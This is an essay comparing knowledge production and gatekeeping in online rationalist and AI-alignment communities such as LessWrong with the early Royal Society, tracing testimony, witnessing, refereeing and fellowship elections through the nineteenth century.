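# Amateur and Professional Knowledge Production: Online Rationalist Communities, Early Science and the Role of Gatekeeping

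## Amateurs, professionals and the kinds of gatekeeping

Scientific research today is mostly paid work, done by people with doctorates whom universities, companies and public institutes hire. Before a journal publishes a result, its editors usually ask other experts to assess the manuscript, a process known as peer review or refereeing. Both practices are newer than science itself. When natural philosophers founded the Royal Society in London in 1660, hardly anyone could make a career of studying nature, and many who studied it lived on private fortunes or income from another trade.

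Since the late 2000s, a few online communities have again been doing research without requiring a degree, a research position or a journal publication. The main example is LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009. Much of the early writing on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, appeared there or on related blogs. Members sometimes compare themselves with the natural philosophers of the seventeenth century. How well the comparison holds depends on what "amateur" means and which kinds of gatekeeping a community does without.

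### Three senses of "amateur"

An amateur may be someone who does research without pay, without formal training in the field, or outside any institution. Most famous amateurs meet only one or two of these conditions.

Charles Darwin was an amateur in the sense that he never needed a salary and held no academic post. *An invitation to a secret society*, an essay in Experimental History by the psychologist Adam Mastroianni that calls for more science outside universities, lists him with Robert Boyle among the independently wealthy. Darwin's training is harder to classify. He took an ordinary Cambridge degree at a time when the university did not examine in natural sciences, but he learned botany from John Henslow and geology from Adam Sedgwick, both professors there, and then spent nearly five years as a naturalist aboard the *Beagle*. Few professors had better access to an audience than he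 did. He served as secretary of the Geological Society of London and became a fellow of the Royal Society in 1839. When Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a theory of natural selection much like his own in 1858, two eminent friends arranged for the Linnean Society to hear both men's papers at one meeting.

Albert Einstein was a patent examiner in Bern when he published his 1905 papers on relativity and light quanta. He did the physics unpaid and had no university job. But he had a diploma from the Zurich Polytechnic, which had trained him to teach mathematics and physics, and the University of Zurich accepted his doctoral thesis that same year. His case is good evidence that a trained physicist could get a hearing in 1905 without a job in physics, but it isn't evidence about people who have never studied the subject.

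Someone might have studied another subject, or none, learned alignment from forum posts and textbooks, and now live on a foundation grant. This person is almost the reverse of Einstein, because they are paid for the research but have no formal training in it. The field uses the term "independent researcher" for people who do research outside universities and companies, usually on grants or savings. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, and its grantees include individuals as well as non-profits and universities. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

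Affiliation is the least reliable of the three conditions, because people can found their own institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, left school early and taught himself, but he is affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that he started. An affiliation of this kind doesn't show that anyone outside the institution has examined his work.

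Calling someone untrained distinguishes them from others in their field only if the field offers training. *Making Entomologists* (2022), a history of Victorian insect-collecting and its magazines, describes a time when entomology had no professionals and no formal qualifications. A Sheffield factory worker who collected butterflies after work and a rich gentleman of science both lacked institutional credentials in the subject, such as a degree, a post or a fellowship. Similarly, no department taught AI alignment in the 2000s. Its first authors were untrained, but the only trained people to compare them with were in neighbouring fields such as machine learning and philosophy.

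### Five points at which a gate can stand

Gatekeeping, defined broadly enough to cover both early science and online communities, is any decision about who may take part, what gets published, what others notice, or who gets credit or money. It does not require a formal rule, and the people doing it may not think of themselves as gatekeepers.

University departments control entry through admissions and hiring. AI alignment research now has similar gates. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is close to Harvard's, according to the publication Transformer. Researchers with no university affiliation can also control entry, and knowing them helps. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone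 he already knows than a "random person from the internet".

*Publication.* Editors and referees decide what a journal publishes. In open-source software, a maintainer has the authority to accept changes into a project. Companies also review papers before publication, and the review may have little to do with quality. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look. This is one anonymous person's account, though it fits the incentives of a company with products to sell.

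*Attention.* Where anyone can post, readers' attention is scarce. Adam Gleave, who founded the research non-profit FAR.AI, says that by the time a machine-learning conference takes place, people have usually seen its big papers on Twitter. The conference still accepts and rejects papers, but it no longer decides what the field reads. On LessWrong, readers' votes help decide what gets read. They add up to a score, called karma, for each post and each author. Journals filter work before publication, while forums filter mostly afterwards, by ranking what has been posted.

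*Credit.* Researchers usually assign credit for an idea by citing its source. Outsiders often fear that professionals will take their discoveries, but in alignment, professionals also complain about newcomers. Academics who study language processing have objected that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they do not engage with the academic venues where those methods appeared.

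Funders also act as gatekeepers. A researcher whose grant is not renewed can still post on forums and submit papers, but may have to find another job. Funders can also steer a whole field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers associated with the company. His organisation has research priorities of its own, so his account is partisan. If he is even half right, a small number of people with money can set the direction of a field that anyone may enter.

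A community can be open at one of these points and closed at the next. The magazines in *Making Entomologists* were open at entry, because the factory worker and the gentleman could both contribute to the same periodical and to that extent belonged to one scientific community. A collector needed no credential to send in a note on a moth, but the editor decided whether to publish it. Each editor had a particular readership in mind, and the editors consciously used their magazines to shape that community according to their own values.

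LessWrong and the Alignment Forum filter contributions at different stages, so "low gatekeeping" is too coarse a description of either. Anyone whose first contribution passes moderation can publish on LessWrong, and most of the filtering happens afterwards, through which posts get attention. The Alignment Forum, which shares LessWrong's software and posts but covers only alignment research, has a small invited membership. To join, a writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators state that working on alignment professionally is not sufficient. An essay that can be published freely on LessWrong may therefore require a member's standing on the Alignment Forum, and a salaried researcher at a large AI company may find the amateurs' forum harder to enter than a conference.

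### The rationalist community

The rationalist community is a network of blogs, forums and meetups that tries to improve human reasoning. It grew from two sites. The first, Overcoming Bias, was a group blog that began in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, and seeded it with a long series of essays on reasoning known as the Sequences. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013. Many core members then left for other projects or for blogs where they didn't have to consider whether a subject belonged on LessWrong, according to the site's *History of Less Wrong*. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex became the best known of these blogs. Sheon Han's *Rat Traps* (2024) observes that most of them had no institutional affiliation, but many of their authors published as if they needed to earn tenure.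 LessWrong declined until some people declared it dead. In 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka took it over and rebuilt it. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, the site then had full-time developers for the first time, after relying on volunteers.

Yudkowsky was working on alignment before LessWrong existed. He founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000 and tried to work on AI safety directly. When he made less progress than he wanted, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required, hoping to find and train people to do it. LessWrong came out of that plan. Few academics worked on the problem, though the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published on it in 2003 and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded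 alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what one feels towards somebody recruiting for a religion. People who wanted to work on alignment could find colleagues on LessWrong instead. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed and colleagues, traces how the field then developed and spread its ideas through research papers, but also through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, which are less typical of an academic discipline.

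In a 2024 survey of LessWrong's users, 70 per cent of the 274 people who gave their education held at least a bachelor's degree, and about 9 per cent held a doctorate. Well over half worked or studied in computing. The figures are rough, because respondents chose whether to take part and the survey covered readers as well as writers, but they show that many people in the community have formal education. Many authors also now earn their living from research, at AI companies, at non-profits or on grants, and some professional alignment researchers publish on LessWrong first, or only there. Krueger, a professor, used the forum to tell its members how badly academics thought of them. In a 2023 post he listed the reasons that alignment researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they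 did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. The list did not include a lack of qualifications, and by then many of these people were staying outside the academic system by choice.

### What the comparison with early science claims

The argument from history is that people without science degrees, research salaries or referees did much of the work that founded modern science, and that writers on the forums can also do without these things. On this view, lacking them is a poor reason to dismiss what someone writes, and might even be an advantage. Mastroianni makes a stronger version of the argument. He holds that science is a "strong-link problem", in which progress depends on how good the best work is and bad work does little harm, and that professions "keep out quacks, but they also keep out revolutionaries". His examples of people who did science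 on the side include Gregor Mendel, a monk, and Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a draper who took up the microscope.

Early science is relevant to LessWrong only if three things are true. First, early science must have had few barriers to entry, and not simply different ones, such as social rank in place of degrees and referees. Second, its openness must have helped. Listing successes such as Mendel and Leeuwenhoek cannot establish this, since nobody has counted the monks and drapers who tried and failed. Third, the problems must be ones that an outsider can work on. Leeuwenhoek could make his own lenses, but many alignment researchers believe that work on the most advanced models now requires a job at the company that owns them.

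Readers would also need a way to tell good work from bad without more effort than they can spare. Mastroianni expects useless ideas to "die from disuse", which is easy to imagine in mathematics, where a proof assistant (software such as Lean or Rocq) can check every step of a formally written proof, whoever wrote it. Readers take most other claims as testimony, on the word of the person who makes them, and large language models (AI systems that produce text, including research-style text and proofs) have made plausible claims very easy to write. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues' finding that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and warns of an intellectual monoculture. The paper proposes a code of conduct as the remedy, so its diagnosis is not entirely disinterested. Still, a community that does not ask for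 credentials needs another way to decide whose word to take, and the natural philosophers of the 1660s had to find one too.

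## How the early Royal Society decided whom to believe

The founders of the Royal Society wanted to base knowledge of nature on experiments, but very few people could watch the important ones. Robert Boyle's air pump was expensive and hard to run. *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), traces at most seven such machines in the decade after the first, two of them doubtful. Everyone else had to rely on what the owners and their guests said. No institution certified anyone as a competent experimenter, so the Society's fellows needed other grounds for believing a report.

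### From Boyle's laboratory to the reader

Robert Hooke, then Boyle's paid assistant, did most of the work of building the pump in 1658 and 1659. Its main part was a glass globe of about thirty quarts, with an opening at the top for apparatus and a brass cylinder underneath. The operator cranked a piston down the cylinder and opened a stopcock, so that some of the air in the globe spread into the cylinder. He then closed the stopcock and pushed that air out through a valve. Given the sizes of the globe and cylinder, each stroke could remove only about a twentieth of the air still in the globe, while more leaked in through the joints.

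The experiment Boyle most wanted to do was the seventeenth in the series he published in 1660. Evangelista Torricelli had found in 1644 that when one fills a long tube with mercury and upends it in a dish of mercury, the column drops only part of the way. Boyle believed the air pressing on the mercury in the dish held the column up. If so, the column should fall when he removed the air.

Boyle set up a three-foot tube, in which the mercury settled at about 29 inches, lowered it into the globe on strings and sealed the opening. The column did not move, although the air now shut in the globe weighed two or three ounces at most, far too little to hold up the mercury by its weight. Boyle inferred that the air was pushing like a compressed spring. When the pumping began, the column dropped at the first stroke and kept dropping for about a quarter of an hour, until it stopped an inch above the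 mercury in the dish. When Boyle let in a little air, it rose again. He blamed leaks for the last inch, which on the modern interpretation means that about 3 per cent of the original pressure remained.

Boyle quickly repeated the experiment in front of John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren, and named them in print as "judicious and illustrious witnesses". All three were professors, so an academic post did add some credibility, though witnesses didn't need one. Boyle justified using several witnesses by comparison with criminal law, where two testimonies could convict a man of murder although each alone was only probable. The argument works best when the witnesses' errors are independent. Three men watching the same tube could correct a mistake in Boyle's observation, but they could also all miss the same leak.

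Boyle described his experiments in enough detail that readers who had not been in the room could picture the scene and feel no need to have been there. *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) calls this "virtual witnessing". Boyle apologised for being "somewhat prolix" but said he wanted to keep readers from distrusting experiments that were new to them. He also paid for engravings that showed his actual pump, down to the shadows. In his reports he visibly separated his observations from his interpretations, and he hedged the interpretations with "perhaps" and "it seems". Philosophers had been arguing for years about whether the space above Torricelli's mercury was empty. Boyle declined to take a side, so readers could accept his observations without taking one either.

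Boyle also reported failures. In experiment 31 he put two polished marble discs, stuck together, inside the globe and expected them to come apart as the air was pumped out. They stayed together, even with a four-ounce weight hanging from the lower one. Boyle again blamed leaks. The arithmetic supports this. If the pump worked as well as it had in experiment 17, the remaining air would have pressed up on a disc of that size with about two pounds of force, more than enough to hold the discs together. But leaks could also look like a convenient excuse, and Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher who became the pump's fiercest critic, emphasized the failure. Readers in 1660 could not have done this calculation with any confidence, so they had to decide whether Boyle was the kind of man who made excuses.

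In principle, readers could also build an air pump and check Boyle's results themselves. He wrote partly to help them do so, but seven years later he had heard of only "one or two engines" in working order and one or two new experiments. By the 1670s he expected that nobody, himself included, would ever repeat many of his trials. Most people who accepted his results had only his written account as evidence.

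### Why a gentleman's word counted

This dependence on reports is consistent with the Society's motto, *Nullius in verba*, if the founders were only refusing allegiance to an authority such as Aristotle. M. J. McGann argued for this reading in a letter to the London Review of Books. The phrase comes from the Roman poet Horace, who says that he is not bound to swear by the words of any master. McGann was objecting to a 1994 piece by Keith Thomas, which took the motto in its usual translation, "take nobody's word for it", and called the principle absurd, since someone who believed only what he had checked for himself could not know who his parents were. McGann's reading makes better sense of what the founders did. It also fits a remark of Boyle's, which Thomas quotes, that it is improper to rely on testimony where "manifest Reason or easy Experiment" can settle the matter. That left room for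 testimony about the air-pump, since few of those experiments were easy.

Thomas was reviewing Shapin's *A Social History of Truth* (1994), the fullest account of how the fellows chose whom to believe. Shapin finds seven rules for judging testimony in the writing of the period. Under six of them, people should prefer reports that were plausible, agreed with other reports, were internally consistent, came first-hand, came from someone knowledgeable, and were given in a manner that inspired confidence. These six all had well-known exceptions. For example, several people might share the same error, or a witness might have rehearsed a consistent story. The seventh rule, to believe people of integrity who had nothing to gain, was the only one without exceptions.

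Shapin argues that the English of the time took gentlemen to be such people. A gentleman lived on his own income, so he had no master or customer to please. His honour also depended on his truthfulness, and calling him a liar invited a duel. According to *A Social History of Truth*, a LessWrong member's chapter-by-chapter summary of Shapin's book, posted under the same title, England had about 16,000 gentlemen in 1600 in a population of four million, and even the poorest of them had some thirty times a labourer's income. The summary does not fully accept Shapin's explanation, because a gentleman caught lying would have kept his rents, and because the English thought gentlemen on the Continent much less truthful, although they too had their honour to lose.

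The code made it awkward to say that a report was false. In 1667 a fellow openly doubted what physicians in Danzig had written about transfusing animal blood into people. Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, took him aside and asked how he would feel if foreigners publicly called one of his own reports false. When the philosopher Henry More disputed one of Boyle's results on water pressure, Boyle remarked that More had been too civil to call him a liar outright, and answered that the whole Society and the king had seen the experiment.

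Such manners kept people talking when they might otherwise have fallen out, but they also protected mistaken reports. From his experiments on floating ice, Boyle expected icebergs to stand lower out of the water than he had heard they did. He accepted both the experiments and the reports, proposing that the icebergs might be resting on the seabed, have large hollows inside, or be floating in unusually salty water. These imaginative explanations gave later travellers something to look for, but also let him avoid saying that a sea captain had misjudged a height.

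The Society took rank into account even when choosing whom to experiment on. For its own transfusion of sheep's blood in 1667, it picked Arthur Coga, who was willing because he was poor and possibly mad. He was also a Cambridge graduate, so the fellows could believe his account of how he felt.

### Getting into the room

Most experiments took place in private houses. Boyle worked in his Dorset manor, then in rooms at an Oxford apothecary's, and from 1668 in the London house of his sister, Lady Ranelagh. Shapin's *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England* (1988) shows that the rules for entering a laboratory were those for entering a gentleman's house. A visitor got in if Boyle knew him and his standing would ordinarily gain him entry, if Boyle knew of him by reputation, or if somebody who met one of these conditions brought or recommended him. One letter of introduction from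 1685 describes its bearer as a diplomat's eldest son and brother-in-law to the Danish king's envoy, but mentions no scientific ability.

Boyle's laboratory was open to a steady stream of strangers, but nearly all of them were people he might have mixed with socially. He could not easily refuse them, and they took up so much of his time that he sometimes hid in the country. In later life he put up a sign reading "Mr. Boyle cannot be spoken with to-day."

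The Society's own meetings were somewhat more formal. Under a statute drafted in 1663, outsiders had to leave when the president took the chair, but barons and privy councillors could stay if they liked, and eminent foreigners could stay with the president's permission. A baron could also become a fellow just by applying. Until 1730 the Society had no formal test of a candidate's scientific knowledge. Anyone who attended a meeting was supposed to take part. The Florentine visitor Lorenzo Magalotti wrote that in 1668 he got as far as the door but turned back, because he was no scholar and thought he would have to give opinions like everyone else. Shapin isn't sure that Magalotti is reliable, but other evidence also suggests that the fellows wanted witnesses more than an audience.

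Fewer people witnessed experiments than the Society's publicity implied. Thomas Sprat, who wrote its official history in 1667, spoke of "threescore or an hundred" agreeing on what they had seen. Attendance probably averaged no more than forty, and Boyle never named more than three witnesses to an experiment at his home.

The fellows at a meeting also saw only the last stage of the work. They distinguished between "trying" an experiment and "showing" it. Hooke, whom the Society appointed as its curator of experiments in 1662, tried experiments in his rooms at Gresham College, where his diary records one failure after another. He brought an experiment to the meeting when it worked. If it then went wrong, the fellows told him to go home and practise. A successful showing was good evidence that Hooke could produce an effect on demand, but the fellows learned little from it about how many attempts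 he had made or what he had changed between them.

### People who did not count as witnesses

Thomas reports Shapin's estimate that Boyle may have had two to six assistants in his London laboratory on a busy day. Historians know the names of only two of them. The assistants ran the apparatus, handled the explosive materials and, at least once, stood outside in the cold to see whether heated water froze faster. Boyle mentions them in his writings mostly when something breaks. Yet some did a good deal of the thinking. Denis Papin, who worked for Boyle in the 1670s, wrote up a long series of air-pump trials and drew some of the conclusions. Boyle acknowledged this but published the book as its author, on the grounds that he had been present at the main experiments and had checked that Papin followed his wishes. LessWrong's rule on human testimony covers a modern version of this arrangement,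 in which the assistant is a language model.

The assistants were at a disadvantage because they were paid. If Boyle paid a man to make an experiment work, others could suspect the man of saying it had worked in order to be paid. This worry has some merit, and people still raise it about research that companies fund. But the fellows applied it selectively. They did not regard Boyle as having an interest, even though he had staked his reputation on the spring of the air. Some assistants also became fellows themselves. The Society made Hooke a fellow within a year of hiring him and waived his fees, and three of the technicians he trained later became fellows too.

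Tradesmen fell under similar suspicion. The Society boasted of admitting men of all ranks and trades, but Sprat thought most fellows had to be gentlemen, "free, and unconfin'd", because merchants might want quick profits or keep useful discoveries secret. Wintroub (2019) explains in *The pharmakon of 'If'* that women were considered dependent on men and so could not be independent witnesses. Margaret Cavendish, Duchess of Newcastle, who wrote books of natural philosophy, was probably the first woman to attend a meeting. The fellows entertained her in 1667 with air-pump experiments, much as they had entertained the Danish ambassador. Lady Ranelagh offered her brother the back of her house for a laboratory and presided over the table where his visitors dined. Neither woman was a fellow.

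Hobbes was outside the Society for a different reason, which was that he thought its whole method was wrong. He was a famous author with aristocratic patrons, and there is no evidence that he asked to join or that the Society turned him away. He thought philosophy should reach conclusions as certain as those of geometry, and that observations from a leaky air pump could never do that. He claimed that the pump's globe was never empty, because air always got in. He also denied that the Society met in public, since its members decided who could enter, and he was right about that. Shapin and Schaffer describe the laboratory as "a restricted public space". Boyle replied politely in print that Hobbes had not disputed a single observation or contributed one of his own. But Hobbes doubted that experiments could settle philosophical questions, so he could not have answered Boyle in that way without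 giving up his case.

### How far Shapin's account holds

Shapin is surely right that the fellows depended on testimony and judged it partly by who gave it. It is less clear that witnesses were credible because they were gentlemen, and Thomas thinks Shapin goes beyond the evidence on this point. Seventeenth-century writers associated candour with simple people about as often as with grand ones, and courtiers, who were as well-born as anybody, had a reputation for flattery.

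One of Shapin's main examples is open to another reading. Divers reported that they felt no great pressure under water, while a mathematician had found that pewter bottles came up from the sea with their sides squeezed in. Boyle trusted the evidence from the bottles over the reports of the divers, whom he described as ignorant and "vulgar" men. The language is snobbish, but Thomas points out that Boyle gave sensible reasons and was correct. Shapin himself notes elsewhere that Boyle accepted what divers told him about the temperature of the sea. Since Boyle believed them about temperature but not about pressure, he cannot have judged their testimony by rank alone.

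The best-known attack on Shapin's account is *Review Essay on Shapin, Social History of Truth* (1997), published as "Blind Trust", by John Schuster, a historian of science, and Alan Taylor, who studied how scientific institutions make decisions. Schuster restates their case in *Schuster and Taylor vs Shapin on the 'Origin of Modern Science'* (2020). They argue that gentlemen disagreed about religion, the constitution and the structure of matter, so trusting gentlemen was no help in deciding which of them to believe. According to Schuster and Taylor, Boyle decided by theory. He thought that matter consisted of small particles in mechanical motion, and he judged reports by how well they agreed with this view and with the established mathematics of fluids. They think his polite talk about plain facts was how he presented his decisions afterwards, and that Shapin mistook it for how he made them.

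Their example from the Society's own records is a project on metals. Hooke held that when two substances penetrate each other's texture, the mixture takes up less room than the two did separately and so is denser than their average. In December 1679 he melted copper and tin together before the fellows and got the result he had predicted. A committee then supervised a series of such mixtures, and each week Hooke reported the results and the fellows suggested the next metals. A mixture of tin and lead came out lighter than his theory predicted. Hooke replied that the result went against Archimedes, meaning that it had to be wrong, and nobody objected. The fellows let the theory overrule the observation even though the project had witnesses, repetition and good manners.

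This is one project, from twenty years after the first air-pump experiments, and Schuster is summarizing his own side of a dispute. But a case that Shapin describes suggests the same thing. In 1661 Christiaan Huygens, a Dutch gentleman as respectable as anyone in the Society, had a pump of his own made. He reported that water carefully purged of air bubbles stayed up in its tube even after he pumped the air out. This was a problem for Boyle, who had treated the fall of the liquid as confirmation of his theory. Boyle wrote that he did not doubt Huygens's reasoning, only "the staunchness of his pump". When Hooke got the same effect in London, the leading fellows decided that Hooke's pump leaked too. Huygens's standing earned him a courteous reply and an invitation to demonstrate, but the fellows accepted his result only after he came over and produced it in front of them, and after Boyle had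 seen it for himself.

Rank seems to have mattered most at the start, when it determined whose reports the fellows would take seriously and who could come and watch experiments. Whether they accepted a surprising claim depended more on what they already believed and on whether someone could demonstrate it in front of them. Schuster accepts that all scientific work involves trust and that the Society regularly repeated and witnessed experiments, but he doubts that its publications showed readers what had happened. In the cases he and Taylor studied, the Society left its internal arguments out of print and presented itself as an impartial reporter of news. This seriously limits virtual witnessing, because readers of Boyle's long reports could picture an experiment in detail only from what he had chosen to include.

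### Contributing by letter

People who could not come to London could write to Oldenburg. He corresponded with natural philosophers across Europe, read their letters aloud at meetings and sent back questions and news. In March 1665 he began printing extracts in a monthly journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*. It was his own business venture, though the Society's council had to license each issue. Oldenburg decided what to translate, shorten or leave out, which made him the gatekeeper for anyone who lived too far away to attend. Written reports from referees began only in 1832.

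The draper Leeuwenhoek was one of these correspondents. He lived in Delft, knew no Latin or English and had never attended university. A local physician, Regnier de Graaf, recommended him to Oldenburg in 1673, and Oldenburg began to publish his observations. Three years later Leeuwenhoek wrote that he had seen enormous numbers of tiny animals swimming in water. No one in London had seen anything like it, and he would not explain how his best microscopes worked. To support the claim, he sent statements from eight local men, most of them clergymen and lawyers. Thomas observes that these men had no technical expertise and were useful because of their position in the town.

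The Society wanted more than the word of the eight respectable men who vouched for Leeuwenhoek. It asked Hooke to find the animals Leeuwenhoek had described, and after some failures he showed them to a meeting in November 1677. The Society elected Leeuwenhoek a fellow in 1680. He had no training in natural philosophy, but the fellows had his detailed letters, the witnesses' testimony, and a demonstration they had watched themselves.

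## How science acquired referees, stricter elections and paid careers

After Henry Oldenburg died in 1677, the Royal Society's secretaries took turns running the *Philosophical Transactions*, and each chose what to print. The journal remained a private venture, but few readers realised this, and the misunderstanding became embarrassing in the 1750s.

### A committee in place of an editor

In 1751 John Hill, a botanist and actor who had failed to become a fellow, published a mocking review of the journal's weakest papers since 1665. One, from 1703, described hunters in Ceylon who waded up to their necks with clay pots over their heads and pulled waterfowl under by the feet. Hill pretended to take it seriously and suggested improvements. His mockery hurt the Society because readers assumed it had approved everything in the journal. The secretary who edited the journal died soon afterwards,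 and the president was too ill to do much, so the Council could change the system without blaming anyone.

In 1752 the Council took over the editing and the costs. Its members formed a Committee of Papers, which met about every six weeks and voted on papers from their abstracts, by secret ballot and without discussion. The committee could consult any fellow "knowing and well skilled" in a subject. To pay for the printing and for each fellow's free copy, the Society raised its admission fee from two guineas to five, according to the *Record of the Royal Society* (1912).

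The committee's purpose was to protect the Society from ridicule, and it did not vouch for the truth of what it printed. From 1752 until 1957 the journal carried a notice that the Society would never give its opinion, "as a body", on any scientific subject, and that authors alone answered for their facts and reasoning. Around 1800 about 65 per cent of the papers read at meetings later appeared in the journal. Most of the filtering happened before papers were read, because only a fellow could "communicate" a paper to the Society, which meant vouching for it. This kept out papers on perpetual-motion machines and attempts to square the circle. It also meant that rejecting a paper was a criticism of the judgement of the fellow who had communicated it.

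### Referees, at first in public

In 1830 two fellows attacked the Royal Society in print. The mathematician Charles Babbage thought British science was in decline. The physician Augustus Granville disagreed, but he concluded from the Society's records that a committee of 21, seldom all present, could not judge papers in so many specialised fields. *A History of Scientific Journals* recounts that he also counted contributions to the *Transactions* and found that the 63 noblemen in the fellowship had made "000 contributions". Both critics treated a paper in the *Transactions* as evidence that its author had contributed to science, which made the committee's decisions matter more than when the journal mainly informed fellows who had missed a meeting.

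In 1831 William Whewell, a Cambridge scholar, proposed that two fellows should write and publish a signed report on each paper. He thought such reports could be "more interesting than the memoirs themselves", according to Ferlier's *Referee Reports*. He and the astronomer John Lubbock refereed the first paper, by George Airy, on the motions of the Earth and Venus. They disagreed about it so strongly that they struggled to write a report both would sign, according to Baldwin's *Peer Review* (2020). Out of politeness, the Society published only enthusiastic reports, so any work on a mediocre paper was wasted.

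In November 1832 the president announced that no paper would appear in the *Transactions* without a written report. Within another year the Society had stopped issuing joint verdicts and publishing the reports. Referees instead wrote separately and in confidence, which made it easier to be frank about an acquaintance. When the zoologist Edwin Ray Lankester advised against a paper on the anatomy of birds by a man he liked, he asked for secrecy because he did not "wish to appear as the special instrument of pain to him". Authors were not anonymous, since the Society wanted to know who they were and what credentials they had.

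Noah Moxham and Aileen Fyfe, historians who have studied the journal's archive, find that refereeing first served to share responsibility for decisions and to protect the Society's prestige and money. People began to associate it with "quality control" only in the mid-twentieth century, according to *What was the function of early peer review?*, a short University of St Andrews account of this research. Nineteenth-century referees pointed out factual and logical errors, but the Society used them mainly for the *Transactions*, whose papers were long, illustrated and expensive. It printed shorter papers in a cheaper periodical, the *Proceedings*, usually without a referee. If refereeing had been mainly for certifying truth, a paper's length should not have mattered so much.

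### Fifteen new fellows a year

The reformers also wanted a smaller Society whose members did research. This meant losing some of the fellows' fees that helped pay for the journal, and offending people of rank. Since 1730 an ordinary candidate had needed a certificate from three fellows, which hung in the meeting room for ten meetings before the vote, while peers could still join through an easier process.

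New statutes in 1847 required each candidate to have six signatures, at least three from fellows who knew him personally. The Council then recommended at most fifteen candidates a year. At the election in June, fellows could cross out a recommended name and write in another. Peers, privy councillors and princes remained exempt, and peers kept this privilege until 1874.

Fellowship gradually became a reward for research. The number of people doing research had grown enormously, but the Society was still electing only fifteen fellows a year when Strachey tried to estimate its eventual size in *On the probable effect of the limitation of the number* (1892). Outsiders wrote about 40 per cent of the papers the Society received in the 1860s and over 60 per cent by the early twentieth century, but they still needed a fellow to submit their work.

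### How geologists graded one another

Geologists still had to judge whether a fellow was right about a particular rock. Martin Rudwick's *The Great Devonian Controversy* (1985) reconstructs, largely from letters and field notes, how British geologists of the 1830s decided whom to believe. They ranked one another informally. At the top was a small group, including Roderick Murchison and Adam Sedgwick, whose opinions on large questions others felt obliged to answer. Below them were competent geologists whom colleagues trusted on the districts or fossils they knew. Lower still were local collectors, whose finds the leading men gladly used but whose theories they felt free to ignore.

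The dispute began in 1834, when Henry De la Beche reported fossil plants in Devon, in rocks he thought were very old. Murchison had not seen the site, but insisted that De la Beche had misread the strata, because he didn't believe that land plants had existed so early. After years of fieldwork and argument, most geologists accepted that much of the disputed rock belonged to a new period, the Devonian, which neither man had proposed at the start. William Lonsdale, the Geological Society's salaried curator, made an important suggestion, that the fossils of south Devon were intermediate between those of two known periods. In Boyle's time his salary might have counted against him, but the leading geologists listened because he knew corals. David Williams, a Somerset clergyman with plenty of local experience, had much more trouble getting them to take his own theory of the Devon rocks seriously.

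Competence had become more important than rank, though it helped if a man could afford to spend months in the field. The grades were also more flexible than a degree, since he could raise his grade by doing good work. But the system depended on the leading geologists knowing one another and meeting regularly to argue.

People outside that circle could be highly skilled without having much standing. Anne Secord's *Science in the Pub* (1994) describes weavers, shoemakers and other working men in Lancashire who studied plants in the early nineteenth century. They met on Sundays in pubs, where their societies kept botany books bought with members' subscriptions. At these meetings the president called out the Latin names of the specimens. One president, the handloom weaver John Horsefield, had learned the Linnaean classes of plants from a sheet of paper fixed to his loom.

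Gentlemen botanists needed these artisans. Edward Hobson, who worked in a Manchester warehouse, supplied mosses to William Hooker, later director of Kew Gardens, and issued sets of dried British mosses under his own name. Artisans could get credit for finding or identifying a plant, but had little say in how botanists classified plants in general. Being able to post specimens helped them get that credit. Hooker could examine a moss himself, and had to take Hobson's word only for where it grew. He could not check a theory this way, because no single specimen would settle whether it was right.

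### Waterston's theory of gases

John James Waterston was an outsider mainly because of his job and where he lived. He had won a medal in John Leslie's physics class at Edinburgh, trained as a civil engineer and worked in the Admiralty's hydrographic office. From 1839 he taught navigation and gunnery to the East India Company's cadets in Bombay. The job left him time for physics but kept him far from other physicists. In 1845 he sent the Royal Society a paper on gases. Francis Beaufort, his former chief at the Admiralty, communicated it, and it was read to the Society on 5 March 1846, according to *Every cloud* (Bushell, 2023).

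Waterston treated a gas as many tiny elastic molecules that fly about and collide. The gas exerts pressure because its molecules keep hitting the walls of the container. If they move twice as fast, each one hits the wall twice as hard and twice as often, so the pressure rises fourfold. For a mixture of gases, he found that the average squared speed of each kind of molecule is inversely proportional to its mass, so all kinds have the same average energy. An oxygen molecule, about sixteen times as heavy as a hydrogen molecule, therefore moves about a quarter as fast.

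According to the historian Stephen Brush's *Waterston, John James* (2008), in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, this was the first statement of the equipartition theorem, though it covered only motion from place to place, not rotation. The paper also contained mistakes. A numerical slip led Waterston to calculate that warming a gas of single atoms takes 4/3 as much heat at constant pressure as at constant volume, when the correct ratio is 5/3.

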